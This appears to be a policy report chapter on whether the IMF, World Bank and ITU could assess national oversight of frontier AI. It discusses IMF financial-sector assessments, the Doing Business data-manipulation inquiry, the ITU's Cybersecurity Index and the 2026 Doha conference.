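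The IMF is revising its surveillance rules again. A new Comprehensive Surveillance Review followed criticism from the United States, the IMF's largest shareholder, and was due before the October 2026 annual meetings in Bangkok, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Read Our New Backgrounder on IMF Surveillance and the Upcoming Review*. In its April agenda, the IMF promised principles for deciding which subjects deserve priority. AI may fare well in the review because the current American government likes the subject much more than climate, though it likes AI for the economic growth.

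### What the IMF does on AI

Most of the IMF's work on AI is economic research and advice. Its *Artificial Intelligence* page lists publications on jobs, productivity, electricity supply and cyberattacks. According to the page, staff are also bringing AI into surveillance and technical assistance. The IMF held a scenario-planning workshop, designed with help from the Windfall Trust, that led to the staff note *Global Economic and Financial Implications of AI*. The page mentions "harmonizing regulations" as part of the IMF's role, but none of the listed work assesses a government's rules for AI developers.

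The AI Preparedness Index might look like a start on such an assessment, since it gives a score to 174 economies. It has four components:

- digital infrastructure
- human capital and labour market policies
- innovation and economic integration
- regulation and ethics

IMF researchers collected existing indicators for each component, converted them to a common scale and averaged them, so each country's score falls between 0 and 1. In the 2023 data, Singapore scored highest, at about 0.80. The United States scored about 0.77 and China about 0.64.

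The fourth component measures how well a country's legal framework adapts to digital business and whether its government is effective enough to enforce the law. A country could do well on both without any officials who could understand a safety evaluation. The United States scored highly when no federal law required developers to test frontier models, and passing such a law would not necessarily raise its score. The index is a reasonable guide to which countries can adopt AI quickly. Georgieva (2026) uses it this way in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, noting that advanced economies are three times better equipped in digital infrastructure than low-income countries.

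The IMF's public warnings dealt more directly with frontier AI in 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic withheld the model from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws on its own. American officials called an emergency meeting with bank executives. Georgieva then said that "we can't protect the international monetary system against massive cyber risks", according to Capacity's *Finance leaders in Washington issue stark warning on AI cyber threats*. In May IMF staff warned that attackers would "inevitably" get through and said banks should prepare to limit the damage and recover. They thought developing countries might suffer disproportionately, according to Dawn's *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI cyber threats* (2026).

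By October Georgieva had further worries. She wrote that the large cloud companies invest in AI developers, which then buy computing capacity from those same companies, so a fall in the market could cascade through all of them and spread losses around the world. She proposed the usual tools of financial policy, such as capital requirements and limits on concentration, along with tests of banks' resilience to cyberattacks. She said the IMF would offer advice, training and, where necessary, money, but only "within our core macroeconomic mandate".

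That phrase could cover a good deal of work on banks but very little on model testing. Georgieva's remarks in Bangkok the next day narrowed it further. According to *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, she said industry self-regulation was appropriate because governments were not well placed to oversee a constantly changing field, though she wanted society and the countries with the biggest AI sectors involved. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued on the same panel that testing should not be completely voluntary. It would be awkward for the IMF to grade governments on a job its managing director doubts they can do.

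Her own staff had been less relaxed. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) write that company safety policies and access restrictions are useful but no substitute for internationally coordinated oversight where financial stability may be at stake. Their note carries the usual disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the Board or management.

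Erin Browne, an under-secretary at the US Treasury, said in October that the IMF was too fixated on risks and should give more weight to opportunities such as AI. The complaint about climate, by contrast, was that the IMF should not be spending time on the subject at all. Washington is happy for the IMF to discuss AI, and was even asking other shareholders to adopt its preferred term, "super intelligence", in a joint statement. It would probably accept an Article IV report on AI and productivity, but resist one that criticised the United States for having no compulsory testing.

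### The opening in the FSAP

Frontier AI can harm a bank in two ways that a financial assessor can legitimately examine. Attackers can use a model to break into the bank, and the bank can come to depend on a model or cloud service that suddenly fails. Adrian and colleagues are most concerned about the two problems combining. Banks share the same cloud services, operating systems and open-source software, so attackers who use AI to find a flaw in one widely used component have a way into many banks at once.

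The FSAP already covers cyber risk, and a review of the programme is meant to let it give priority to topics such as AI. An assessor could start from existing texts. The 2024 Basel principles include one on operational risk and resilience, which covers banks' dependence on outside suppliers, and a separate IMF paper from 2026 describes good practice in cyber supervision, including regular testing and oversight of suppliers. A team could ask a bank supervisor:

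- which banks use which AI suppliers, and for what
- how long a bank could operate if its main supplier shut down
- whether the banks test themselves against AI-assisted attacks
- how quickly they report a serious incident, and what the supervisor does then

Many supervisors would struggle with the first item. Adrian and colleagues write that monitoring of critical suppliers is at an early stage, with few standard measures and uneven coverage between countries. A finding of this kind would be useful, and the IMF could make it without new powers.

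The IMF's Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) could also reach AI developers indirectly. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, financial authorities oversee technology suppliers that they have designated as critical to the financial sector, and Britain has a similar regime. If a frontier developer became a critical supplier, the FSAP team could examine how the authorities supervise it. But the checks would cover whether the service stays up and keeps data safe, so a model could pass them and still help somebody build a biological weapon.

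The Financial Stability Board (FSB) would be the most natural source of the standard for such an assessment. It is a club, and the IMF has already endorsed its standard on failing financial institutions. In November 2024 the FSB told the G20 that AI could endanger the financial system through dependence on suppliers, markets moving together, cyberattacks, and poor models or data. It later suggested how authorities could monitor these dangers. In 2026 it has been revising its principles on cyber resilience and reviewing how countries apply them. One review urged the Dutch authorities to expand cyber testing and analyse the risks from outside suppliers across the country, according to the FSB's *Cyber Resilience* page.

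None of this amounts to a frontier AI standard. The FSB has drafted sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI, but it presents them as less than a standard, and they don't cover the risks from frontier models themselves. Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair, warned the G20 in August about cyber risk from those models. In October he said he had become more optimistic over the previous month that countries would align their standards for testing AI. If they do, the FSB could write a version for finance, and the IMF's Board could endorse that too. Until then, an FSAP team can describe what it finds about AI and make recommendations, but it has no agreed standard to grade countries against.

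Staffing would be a smaller problem than usual, at least for this narrow job, because the IMF already has cyber specialists and people who know how bank supervisors work. These staff are much less equipped to judge the models. In their note, Adrian and colleagues rely heavily on Anthropic's own documents to discuss Mythos, with some independent confirmation from Britain's AISI, and they caution supervisors against relying too much on benchmark scores and developers' certifications. The IMF would have to hire or borrow people who could check developers' claims independently.

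The timetable may be a worse obstacle. The IMF completed three financial system assessments in the six months before April 2026. Even countries that must accept the FSAP go years between reviews, while developers release new models every few months. Any findings about particular AI systems would be out of date long before the next visit, though an assessor could still judge whether a supervisor's procedures are sound, since these change more slowly.

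### Pressure on countries that do not borrow

The United States has about 16.5% of the votes at the IMF. Amending the treaty or changing quotas requires 85%, so the United States alone can block either. Adding a subject to surveillance or endorsing a standard requires only a majority of the votes cast, although the Board prefers to work by consensus. Other members could therefore formally endorse an AI standard over American objections. They could not make the United States accept a graded assessment, because those are voluntary. The drop in climate coverage also suggests that staff would take the largest shareholder's displeasure into account even without a vote.

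China has about 6% of the votes and no veto, but it could decline a graded assessment too. Both countries let the IMF in for Article IV consultations, which gives it an advantage over a new body that would have to negotiate access.

The IMF has no penalty for countries that ignore it. Neither country borrows from the IMF, nor do the few other states that host developers of advanced models. A bad report might embarrass a finance minister or worry investors, but the IMF has struggled to influence the policies of large economies even on government debt, where its expertise is beyond question. *The IMF's policy advice needs a louder voice* (Mühleisen, 2026) describes the public finances of some systemically important economies as having gone "from uncomfortable to alarming". The same governments seem unlikely to defer to the IMF on AI.

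Poorer countries would have more reason to listen. Besides lending to 39 countries in those six months, the IMF gave training and technical help to 158. Many of them would welcome advice on protecting their banks. But an AI standard enforced through IMF loans would apply to countries that mostly have no frontier developer. The IMF's climate work was partly limited in the same way, because the Resilience and Sustainability Trust could pay for reforms only in countries eligible to borrow from it.

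### The test case at the IMF

Suppose country A, where the developer voluntarily submits its models for testing, is one of the countries that must accept an FSAP. The Article IV team would study the developer closely as a source of investment, tax revenue and stock market risk. It might add a paragraph saying that A relies on voluntary testing and that a serious incident could hurt confidence. The FSAP team would then ask the bank supervisor about attacks and suppliers, and could read confidential files on both. It would have no reason to see the developer's test results and no authority to demand them from A's technology ministry.

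The team could assess the incident half of the standard a little better. If A's banks have to report cyber incidents to their supervisor, the team could check the log to see how fast the reports arrived, but it would miss any incident that began inside the developer and never reached a bank. Nobody would grade A on the testing half, which it should fail. A reader of the two reports might well conclude from the good state of A's banks that its oversight was also in good order.

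Country B, which only uses the models, could probably refuse an FSAP but may want one. The team could check whether B's banks know which models they depend on and whether anybody at the central bank can read a foreign test report. It could also suggest a rule requiring banks to ask suppliers for proof of independent testing. Such a rule would satisfy part of the standard for B, and IMF staff could help the central bank write it.

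If B were also borrowing, the IMF might make incident reporting by banks a loan condition, provided weak cyber defences threatened the programme's goals. It could not easily justify a condition on the models B's hospitals use or on what its ministries buy. B would get good advice for one sector and possibly a deadline for following it. But it would learn nothing about whether A's testers are trustworthy, even though its banks rely on A's models.

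## The World Bank

The World Bank lends for hospitals, schools and government computer systems, most of which lie outside the IMF's work. If country B's clinics began using AI to read X-rays, Bank money or advice might well have helped them do so. The Bank therefore has a good reason to care how B oversees AI. Its reasons for examining country A, which hosts a frontier developer, are much weaker.

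### Development and politics

Two parts of the Bank do most of its lending to governments. The International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD) lends mainly to middle-income countries and has 189 members, including the United States and China. The International Development Association (IDA) gives grants and very cheap loans to the poorest countries. The IBRD is meant to help its members develop "by facilitating the investment of capital for productive purposes", according to the World Bank's *Articles of Agreement of the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development* (1944). The Bank came to advise governments on laws and institutions as well as lend to them, because an investment such as a power station does poorly in a country that cannot collect its electricity bills.

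Article IV of the World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement* forbids the Bank and its officers from interfering in a member's politics. They may consider only economic factors in their decisions, and must weigh these impartially. Lawyers disagree about how broadly to read "economic". In *The Lawful Scope of Human Rights Criteria in World Bank Credit Decisions*, Ciorciari considered whether human rights violations could count as economic factors. A Bank lawyer could make a similar case for AI, because a faulty system in a hospital or a benefits office costs the country money. The Bank would have a weaker case for telling a government to stop the release of a model that might help terrorists, because most governments would call that a national security matter.

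For a country that only uses AI, oversight almost certainly counts as development. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, which is about AI, advises governments to look for gaps in their rules, clarify who is responsible and strengthen enforcement. It treats voluntary standards as a starting point that public oversight should complement. For a country that hosts a developer, the Bank would have to argue that other members' development depends on the host's testing rules. That argument is decent but a stretch for an institution that normally asks what would help the country it is working with.

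The Articles might not stop the Bank from trying to assess countries against frontier AI standards. For years, the Bank graded both rich and poor countries in its *Doing Business* report, although it had "no explicit mandate" in that field, according to *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019).

### How the Bank assesses countries

Three of the Bank's tools give an idea of what an AI assessment could look like. Its climate and development reports examine how climate change will affect a country's growth and what the government could do about it. The GovTech Maturity Index measures how far governments have moved their systems and services online. The Public Expenditure and Financial Accountability framework (PEFA), which the Bank runs with the IMF, the European Commission and several governments, grades how well a state manages public money.

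| Tool | Who starts it | Who collects the data | Public scores | What a weak result changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate and development report | The Bank, in discussion with the government | Bank staff, using official data and consultations | None, but the Bank publishes the report | Which loans and reforms the Bank proposes |
| GovTech Maturity Index | The Bank, for nearly all countries at once | Officials who fill in an online questionnaire, and Bank staff who check it or search public sources | Yes, with countries sorted into four groups | Little by itself, though it can support a request for a digital project |
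| PEFA | The government, often at a donor's suggestion | A team of officials, donor staff or consultants, working from government records | Grades from A to D, if the government agrees to publish | Which reforms donors will pay for, and sometimes how they channel their aid |

The GovTech index would be the easiest to copy but the least useful, because a ministry could report that it had an AI safety office without anyone checking what the office did. PEFA is a better model because its assessors grade how an institution works and need records to support the grade. But all three tools matter mainly to governments that want the Bank's help.

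### Small AI and other people's standards

Most of the Bank's AI work concerns what it calls small AI, cheap tools that run on ordinary devices and solve local problems. Low-income countries account for less than 1% of ChatGPT use, according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026), and 2.2 billion people are offline. At the launch of the 2026 report, the Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, said developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit, as quoted in the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). That is probably true for a rural clinic, but this work gives the Bank's staff little practice in judging a safety evaluation of a frontier model.

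The Bank knows much more about what happens when poor countries adopt rules that others wrote, the subject of its *World Development Report 2025* (2025). Low-income countries sit on 7% of the active technical committees at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and high-income countries on 84%. An advanced economy sends an average of 525 delegates a year to ISO meetings, while a low-income country sends nine. Poor countries also have few people who can check compliance. Ethiopia has fewer than 100 accredited auditors for ISO standards, while Germany has 12,000.

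The Bank recommends a sequence it calls "adapt, align, author". A poor country first adapts an international standard to what its firms and regulators can manage, then aligns with the full text as they become more capable, and helps to write new standards where it has the expertise. Copying the strictest rules too early leads to patchy enforcement and corruption. But the Bank treats adapting as a last resort, because local industry may weaken the rules and make them hard to tighten later.

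This supports interpreting the frontier AI standard proportionately in country B, which could begin with incident reports from hospitals and ministries and add private companies once its office could handle them. The same report also warns against applying a global standard too uniformly. Rules against money laundering took too little account of conditions in individual countries, and in the Pacific islands international banks cut ties with local ones, which made it harder to trade and send money home. If poor AI grades led developers or cloud companies to withdraw from small markets, the assessment would hurt people who had nothing to do with the risk.

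### What *Doing Business* measured

The Bank has already run one assessment that nearly every government took seriously. *Doing Business* began in 2003 with five indicators in 133 countries. Its last edition combined ten indicators into a single ranking of 190 economies by how easy it was to run a business. The Bank's staff sent standard scenarios to lawyers, accountants and freight forwarders in each country's largest city, or its two largest if the country had more than 100 million people. To measure construction permits, for example, they asked respondents in every country about the same hypothetical warehouse.

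About 62% of the Doing Business index rewarded countries for having less of something, such as fewer procedures or lower costs, according to *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, a report by the Bank's internal evaluator, the Independent Evaluation Group. A government could therefore raise its ranking by removing a procedure, even one that protected people. The index also mostly measured the law as written. Doshi and colleagues describe research comparing it with surveys of firms, which found that some firms in low-ranked countries got permits faster than firms in high-ranked ones.

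The Doing Business report still led governments to change many laws. The Independent Evaluation Group counts 2,960 reforms that the report tracked in 184 economies over about a decade. Vladimir Putin's decrees of 2012 called for Russia to rise from 120th to 20th in the report's ranking by 2018. By 2015, more than 50 countries had committees that used the indicators to plan reforms. Doshi and colleagues found that, between 2007 and 2014, those countries on average made 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places, while the others made 1.2 a year and fell 13 places.

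Governments that set up a committee may have been keener to reform anyway, so the committees do not deserve all the credit. But countries with committees gained nearly twice as many places in the rankings for each reform, which suggests that they chose reforms with the rankings in mind. In a separate experiment, professional investors judged investment opportunities differently when they saw the rankings. The rankings gave the Bank leverage without a loan, especially over emerging economies that wanted foreign capital.

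### How China kept its rank

China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition of Doing Business, and its officials complained repeatedly that the rank ignored their reforms. The draft of the 2018 edition ranked China 85th. Its score had improved, but the scores of countries near it had improved more. A manager approved that draft for printing on 16 October 2017.

The next day, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to calculate China's score with Hong Kong's data added, which would have lifted China to 70th. The Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, the firm's lawyers Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) found that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive and now head of the IMF, took over the issue and, for political reasons, ruled out using Hong Kong's data.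 The team then considered counting only whichever of Beijing and Shanghai scored higher, but that change would have raised other countries too.

Finally, a few managers worked with Simeon Djankov, a founder of *Doing Business* who was advising Georgieva, to find individual answers that they could defend changing. They altered three, on starting a business, legal rights in lending and paying taxes. One change was especially easy to defend because experts disagreed about the effect of a law that only China had. China's score rose by nearly a point, and the Bank published the report with China back at 78th.

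At the time, the Bank was asking its members for more capital and needed China's support. A senior director told the investigators that Georgieva thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism". Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reports that Georgieva disputed the findings about her role. The IMF's Board later concluded that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly. Djankov denied any role in revising the report, but the investigators found his colleagues' account more credible because emails supported it. The investigators found no proof that Kim ordered the changes, and they did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct.

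In the 2020 edition, Jordan was due to top the list of most improved countries until the team raised Saudi Arabia's score to move it ahead of Jordan, which also changed the data for the United Arab Emirates. Azerbaijan lost nearly two points after Djankov told staff not to count some of its reforms, most of which they had checked and found genuine. Djankov said the decision was correct. Machen and colleagues found no sign that the president's office or the Board was involved in any of these changes.

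They blamed pressure from above, staff who feared for their jobs and a lack of written procedures. The Bank had published corrected data for the four countries in December 2020 (World Bank, 2020). In September 2021 it released the inquiry's report and ended *Doing Business* (World Bank, 2021).

The successor, Business Ready or B-READY, scores regulations, public services and how efficiently firms can operate in practice. The Bank surveys firms as well as experts and publishes the detailed data, according to the World Bank's *General Methodology*. B-READY has no single overall ranking. The World Bank's *Subnational Business Ready (B-READY) Manual and Guide* (2025), which covers the local version, has a section on dealing with undue pressure over data.

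These are real improvements, but they have not ended the competition over rankings. AzRanking announced in *World Bank's Business Ready 2025 Report highly rates Azerbaijan's financial services* that Azerbaijan ranked first of 101 countries for financial services. Assessing the Bank's large shareholders is a harder test. The World Bank's *Economies covered by B-READY* lists the United States in the 2025 edition and China in the 2026 edition.

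### Grading a shareholder on AI

The Bank's managers came under pressure over one country's rank among the 190 in *Doing Business*. A failing grade for the United States on testing frontier models would attract much more attention, and it would concern an industry that Washington considers strategic. The United States has nearly 16% of the votes at the IBRD, enough to block any change to its Articles, and by custom chooses the Bank's president.

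The grades would also be easier to manipulate. The managers who helped China searched for answers on which experts could reasonably disagree, and almost every answer in an assessment of frontier AI would be of that kind. For example, assessors would have to judge whether a regulator's staff can really challenge a developer's evaluation. An official who wanted a better grade for an important country would therefore rarely need to falsify anything.

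Machen and colleagues recommended protections that an AI assessor could adopt from the start, including written procedures, outside audits, release of the underlying data and no early access to the results for anyone outside the team. Releasing the data would be the difficult part, because a host country would want its files on frontier models kept secret. Outside auditors allowed to read those files could partly make up for that secrecy.

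The Bank should also avoid ranking countries on AI. China fell to 85th in the Bank's ranking despite improving, which was bound to annoy its government. A grade against a fixed standard would not fall when a country improved. But presidents paid attention because of the ranking. "Once you start keeping score everyone wants to win", Bank staff wrote in 2005. Unranked AI grades might be fairer but get as little notice as the average ROSC.

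### Paying for regulators and judging them

The Bank's money gives it more leverage over poor countries. The 26 poorest increasingly rely on IDA grants and almost interest-free loans because commercial lenders have largely stopped financing them, according to The News International's *26 poorest countries in worst financial shape since 2006*. If the Bank offered to pay for an AI oversight office, many of these governments would accept. The United States does not borrow from the Bank, and China borrows very little relative to the size of its economy. Rich states also fund IDA through donations, so the Bank would lose more by offending them than they would by ignoring it.

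The Bank would also be poorly placed to grade an office that it pays for. It sells advice to some of its members, and after the 2018 edition of *Doing Business* its leaders worked with Chinese officials on projects to improve China's results. Saudi Arabia also had large advisory contracts with the Bank. Employees told the investigators that colleagues who advised governments lobbied them for better scores. The index's own staff could give such advice too, provided that they did not then score the country on the same indicators, but several employees said this rule could not prevent conflicts of interest. The Bank later stopped the index's staff from advising on its indicators, but the investigators pointed out that the Bank as a whole still had an interest in showing that its advice worked.

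The World Bank similarly says a national standards body that certifies products should not also decide which other certifiers are competent, although poor countries often combine the two jobs to save money.

For frontier AI, the sensible arrangement is for the Bank to build regulators and for another institution to grade them. The drawback is that Bank staff who had spent three years with a regulator would know its weaknesses better than a visiting team. They could share their files with the assessors, provided that they had no say in the grade and that the Bank did not use the grade to measure the success of its own project.

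### Country B as a client

In country B, the Bank could start with a small grant for an office inside the existing cyber agency. Lawyers would draft a duty to report serious incidents and a rule that public bodies must see proof of independent testing before they buy an AI system. The grant could pay for an incident log, a few technical staff and training at an AI security institute. Even before B passed any law, the Bank could ask for the same proof whenever its own projects paid for an AI system.

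Staffing would be the weak point, because anyone who can read a foreign test report can earn far more at a private company, and B would have to keep paying them after the grant ended. An assessor who came a year later would learn more from the payroll than from the law. If the office had lost its only engineer and logged no incidents, B should get a poor grade even if its statute was good, and the Bank should not soften that grade.

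Country A would not ask for any of this. The Bank could still assess A's law without permission by sending questions to lawyers and researchers there, as it did for *Doing Business*. They would report that testing was voluntary, and A would fail that half of the standard. The IMF could not do this, because its graded assessments need the country's consent. But the Bank would not see the regulator's files. Its managers would also have to publish the grade while asking A's finance ministry to contribute to IDA.

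## The International Telecommunication Union

The ITU makes no loans, so it would risk less than the World Bank by giving a country a bad grade. Its 194 member states, including the United States and China, have one vote each. It writes technical standards and already compares its members' cybersecurity, so in principle it could both draft a frontier AI standard and assess countries against it.

### Binding rules for radio, voluntary ones for the rest

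Most of the ITU's binding rules concern radio. The Radio Regulations are a treaty that divides the spectrum between uses such as aviation, broadcasting and mobile phones, and governments revise them every three or four years. A government that plans a satellite network sends the details to the ITU, which publishes them so that other governments can object to likely interference. After the governments have negotiated, the ITU enters the frequencies in a master register if the plan fits the treaty. Registered frequencies are entitled to protection from later users. States mostly comply because interference would ruin their own services too.

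An elected board of twelve handles disputes, but it cannot fine anyone. Iran complained that Starlink, the American satellite internet service, was operating on its territory without permission. The board agreed and pressed the United States and Norway, the governments responsible for the network, to stop it, but terminals in Iran kept working. In *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth at The Media Institute*, Roth (2026), who runs the US government's telecoms agency, defended satellites as a way to keep information flowing when authoritarian governments shut networks down. Many people will side with the Iranian users, but the case is still relevant to an AI assessor because a ruling under a binding treaty achieved little once Washington disagreed with it.

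The ITU calls its other rules Recommendations. It has several thousand, mostly specifications that let equipment from different makers work together, such as the H.264 format for compressing video. Each is voluntary unless a government writes it into its own law.

A frontier AI standard could realistically become only a Recommendation. A binding version would need a new treaty or a change to the ITU's constitution, which takes two-thirds of the delegations at its top conference. In the United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), Washington asked for no change at all to the founding texts. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, said in July that binding global frameworks for AI were essentially unachievable in the current political climate, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

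### How members approve a Recommendation

A government or member company first proposes a topic to one of the ITU's study groups, which are standing committees of experts on subjects such as security or multimedia. If the group accepts it, volunteers from governments and companies draft a text over several meetings, often for a year or more. Approval then follows one of two routes, depending on the subject.

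Purely technical texts take the fast route. The ITU posts the draft for four weeks, and if nobody raises a substantive objection, it becomes a Recommendation without another meeting. Texts with consequences for regulation or policy take much longer. The ITU first asks all its member states whether the study group may consider approving them, and at least 70% of those that reply must agree. At the group's next meeting, the text passes only if no member state in the room opposes it.

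A standard saying that "a state must require independent testing" has consequences for regulation, so it would have to take the slow route, and either the United States or China could block it alone. The drafters could avoid this by writing only about test methods, as they did with F.748.44, a March 2025 Recommendation that its backers call the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models (the large models that underlie most AI products). But an assessor could not use a text about benchmarks to grade a government, just as it could not use the EU code or the AI security institutes' guidance.

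The ITU's members could also leave the drafting to a club and endorse its text by resolution, as the IMF's Executive Board does with financial standards. A resolution needs only a majority, although delegates prefer consensus. The ITU would then be a conduit, which seems a better use of it than asking 194 governments to negotiate the details of model testing.

### Resolution 214

The ITU's members set out its mandate on AI in *Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2022). The resolution directs the ITU, "within its mandate and core competencies", to continue its work on AI related to telecommunications, including studies and training on how AI can make networks more efficient, and to help build the networks that AI needs. It mentions that UNESCO, the OECD and others are writing principles and standards for AI, and does not direct the ITU to assess how any country oversees AI.

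The secretariat has interpreted this mandate broadly. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) counts more than 100 ITU activities on AI by the end of 2025. The Secretary-General's report groups them under solutions and knowledge, skills and capacity, and standards and policy. They include a start-up competition, AI clubs in African schools, advice to farmers in Lesotho, and a large annual summit called AI for Good. The ITU also helps to run the UN's scientific panel and governance dialogue on AI. It counts over 470 AI standards and related publications, including those still in development.

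Most of the standards work the report describes concerns AI used inside networks for tasks such as balancing traffic, managing 5G equipment or predicting call quality. Some of it is closer to safety. One study group is writing standards on security threats to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, and on how to establish an agent's identity. Another has a new standard for monitoring machine-learning systems. The secretariat has asked for more money to continue this work, but the Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026) calls for budget discipline and no nominal increase in the unit on which members' contributions are based.

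### What the Doha conference decided

Every four years the member states meet at a Plenipotentiary Conference, which sets the ITU's strategy and budget and can revise its resolutions. Members submitted six proposals to amend Resolution 214 on artificial intelligence to the latest conference, held in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. The American proposal would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", deleted references to shared concerns and prohibited any ITU work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics, according to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. The other five came from the African, Arab and European groups, Australia, and China with India and Viet Nam. CircleID's contributor, who criticises the American proposal, describes the others as modest.

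The United States was trying to narrow Resolution 214, which it had helped to write. *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), by Canada and the United States, was one of the drafts that members used to put the resolution together.

CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of the 194 member states attended the conference and 158 signed the Final Acts, its collected decisions. The 21 that attended without signing did not necessarily object to anything about AI, since the Final Acts cover all of the ITU's work. The ITU posted a provisional version on the last day, but only its authorised users can open it.

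The public account of the outcome is short. According to Gibson's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026), delegates agreed to promote "the secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", support international AI standards and best practices for more efficient and resilient communications, and help developing countries build skills. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) describes this as an expansion of the ITU's AI work. That may be right, but the agreed priorities do not mention testing frontier models or assessing governments.

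It is not public whether or how the members changed Resolution 214, or whether they adopted the American prohibition on AI governance work. The ITU evidently kept its technical AI work, but the announcement is consistent with a ban on governance work. Such a ban would rule out the ITU as an assessor until at least the next conference, in 2030. Without one, the ITU would still need a new decision from its members before it could grade any country's oversight of frontier AI.

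### The Global Cybersecurity Index

The members have made a decision of this kind before. The ITU has published the Global Cybersecurity Index since 2015 under resolutions on security, without changing its treaties. The index includes nearly every country and has five parts, worth 20 points each. Its questions cover matters well outside telecommunications, including criminal law. An AI index could follow this precedent, and the questions would be easy to adapt.

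| Part of the index | What it asks about now | What an AI version might ask about |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Laws against cybercrime, rules on data protection and reporting breaches | A law requiring tests before release, a duty to report AI incidents |
| Technical | A national team that responds to cyber incidents | A body that can test models or read foreign test reports |
| Organisational | A national strategy and an agency responsible for it | A named regulator with a budget |
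| Capacity development | Training, public campaigns, support for research | Courses for officials and evaluators |
| Cooperation | Agreements with other countries and with companies | An agreement to receive another country's test results |

Each government names a contact person, who fills in an online questionnaire of about 80 questions and supplies documents or links as evidence. ITU staff check that the evidence supports the answers and ask the government for anything missing. If a government does not reply, the staff answer from public sources and invite it to comment. Outside experts advise on how to weight the questions. Nobody visits the country to check whether the agency named in the questionnaire does its job well.

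The ITU acknowledges this limit and says the index measures commitment to cybersecurity. A highly committed country can still suffer serious attacks. In the edition published in June 2021, the United States scored a perfect 100, weeks after an attack by criminals had led the operator of the Colonial Pipeline to shut off a main source of fuel for the East Coast. The score was consistent with the index's criteria, because the United States did have the laws, agencies and training programmes that the questionnaire covers.

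That edition also ranked countries, and governments advertised their positions much as they had with *Doing Business*. India rose from 47th to 10th in a single edition. Some of that may have been real progress, but a country's defences rarely improve so fast, and part of the rise could have come from preparing better answers to the questionnaire. A ministry can gain points within months by publishing a strategy or signing a cooperation agreement, whereas training investigators takes years and may earn no more points.

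For the 2024 edition, the ITU dropped the ranking and sorted countries into five tiers. Countries scoring at least 95 are in the top tier, "role-modelling", and those scoring from 85 up to 95 are in the second, "advancing". The average score had risen to about 66, and 46 countries reached the top tier, including the United States and Britain but not China, which was in the second. Tiers should reduce the disputes over single places in the ranking that did serious damage at the World Bank, though a country on 94 points still has a strong reason to look for one more document to raise its score. The index also shows little about the differences between the countries in the top tier, and an AI version would need to distinguish between exactly these richer, better-organised states.

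The index reaches countries that no FSAP team will visit for years, and its questions give small governments a usable list of what to set up. It would be a fair way to find out which states have an office that deals with AI incidents, but grading those offices would require an assessor who could ask to see their files.

### Measuring readiness for AI

The ITU's current work on assessing AI has a different purpose. Its AI readiness framework covers factors that help people use AI in fields such as farming, health or transport. These include open data, research, infrastructure, common standards, a developer community and places to test systems. The ITU has studied use cases to decide how to weight each factor, and it describes the framework as a toolkit for building capacity.

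The ITU also surveys governments about their AI policies, infrastructure and training needs. It ran the first survey in 2023, launched another in November 2025 and was still analysing the answers in March 2026. Another guide, *From AI Readiness Analysis to Action*, is meant to help governments turn an assessment into a list of priorities.

This could help country B, the test-case country that only uses models, to run a sensible pilot in its hospitals. But a country with good data and plenty of developers could do well on readiness while letting those developers release anything they liked. Still, adding questions about testing to the survey would take very little effort and would produce a list of national AI rules that a more demanding assessor could later check.

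### The dispute over a larger role

Governments have argued for decades about how far the ITU should move beyond telephones and radio. Most of the argument is about the internet, whose technical rules come largely from bodies open to engineers, companies and campaigners as well as governments. Some states want the ITU, where only governments vote, to make more of these decisions.

Their case is partly about equality. A small country has the same vote as the United States at the ITU, but few of its engineers can spend years in standards meetings elsewhere. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the ITU's head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, makes a similar appeal on AI, promising a neutral platform where everyone has "a voice and seat at the table". Developing countries have also sought practical help. MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*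 credits Egypt with a resolution that commits the ITU's development arm to technical assistance, particularly for poorer members.

The dispute in Doha was over the International Telecommunication Regulations, a second ITU treaty, which covers cross-border telecoms services. In 2012 governments met to update it and split over provisions related to the internet. Eighty-nine signed the new version at the conference, but the United States and most European countries did not. Before the Doha meeting, African countries proposed changing how the ITU reviews the treaty, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. Other proposals would have reopened negotiations or ended the reviews. The ITU's closing announcement does not explain how the members settled this either.

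The Internet Society (2026), a non-profit that promotes an open internet, opposed new treaty talks and centralising control over the internet's addresses and routing at the ITU. It prefers voluntary standards that anyone can help write. It supports ITU studies of AI if they stay within the agency's technical remit and do not duplicate work done elsewhere. The EU also wants the ITU to keep to its mandate and opposes reopening the treaty. Washington objects more sharply, with Roth warning against "mission creep" towards an internet regulator in a forum where many member states reject free expression as a principle.

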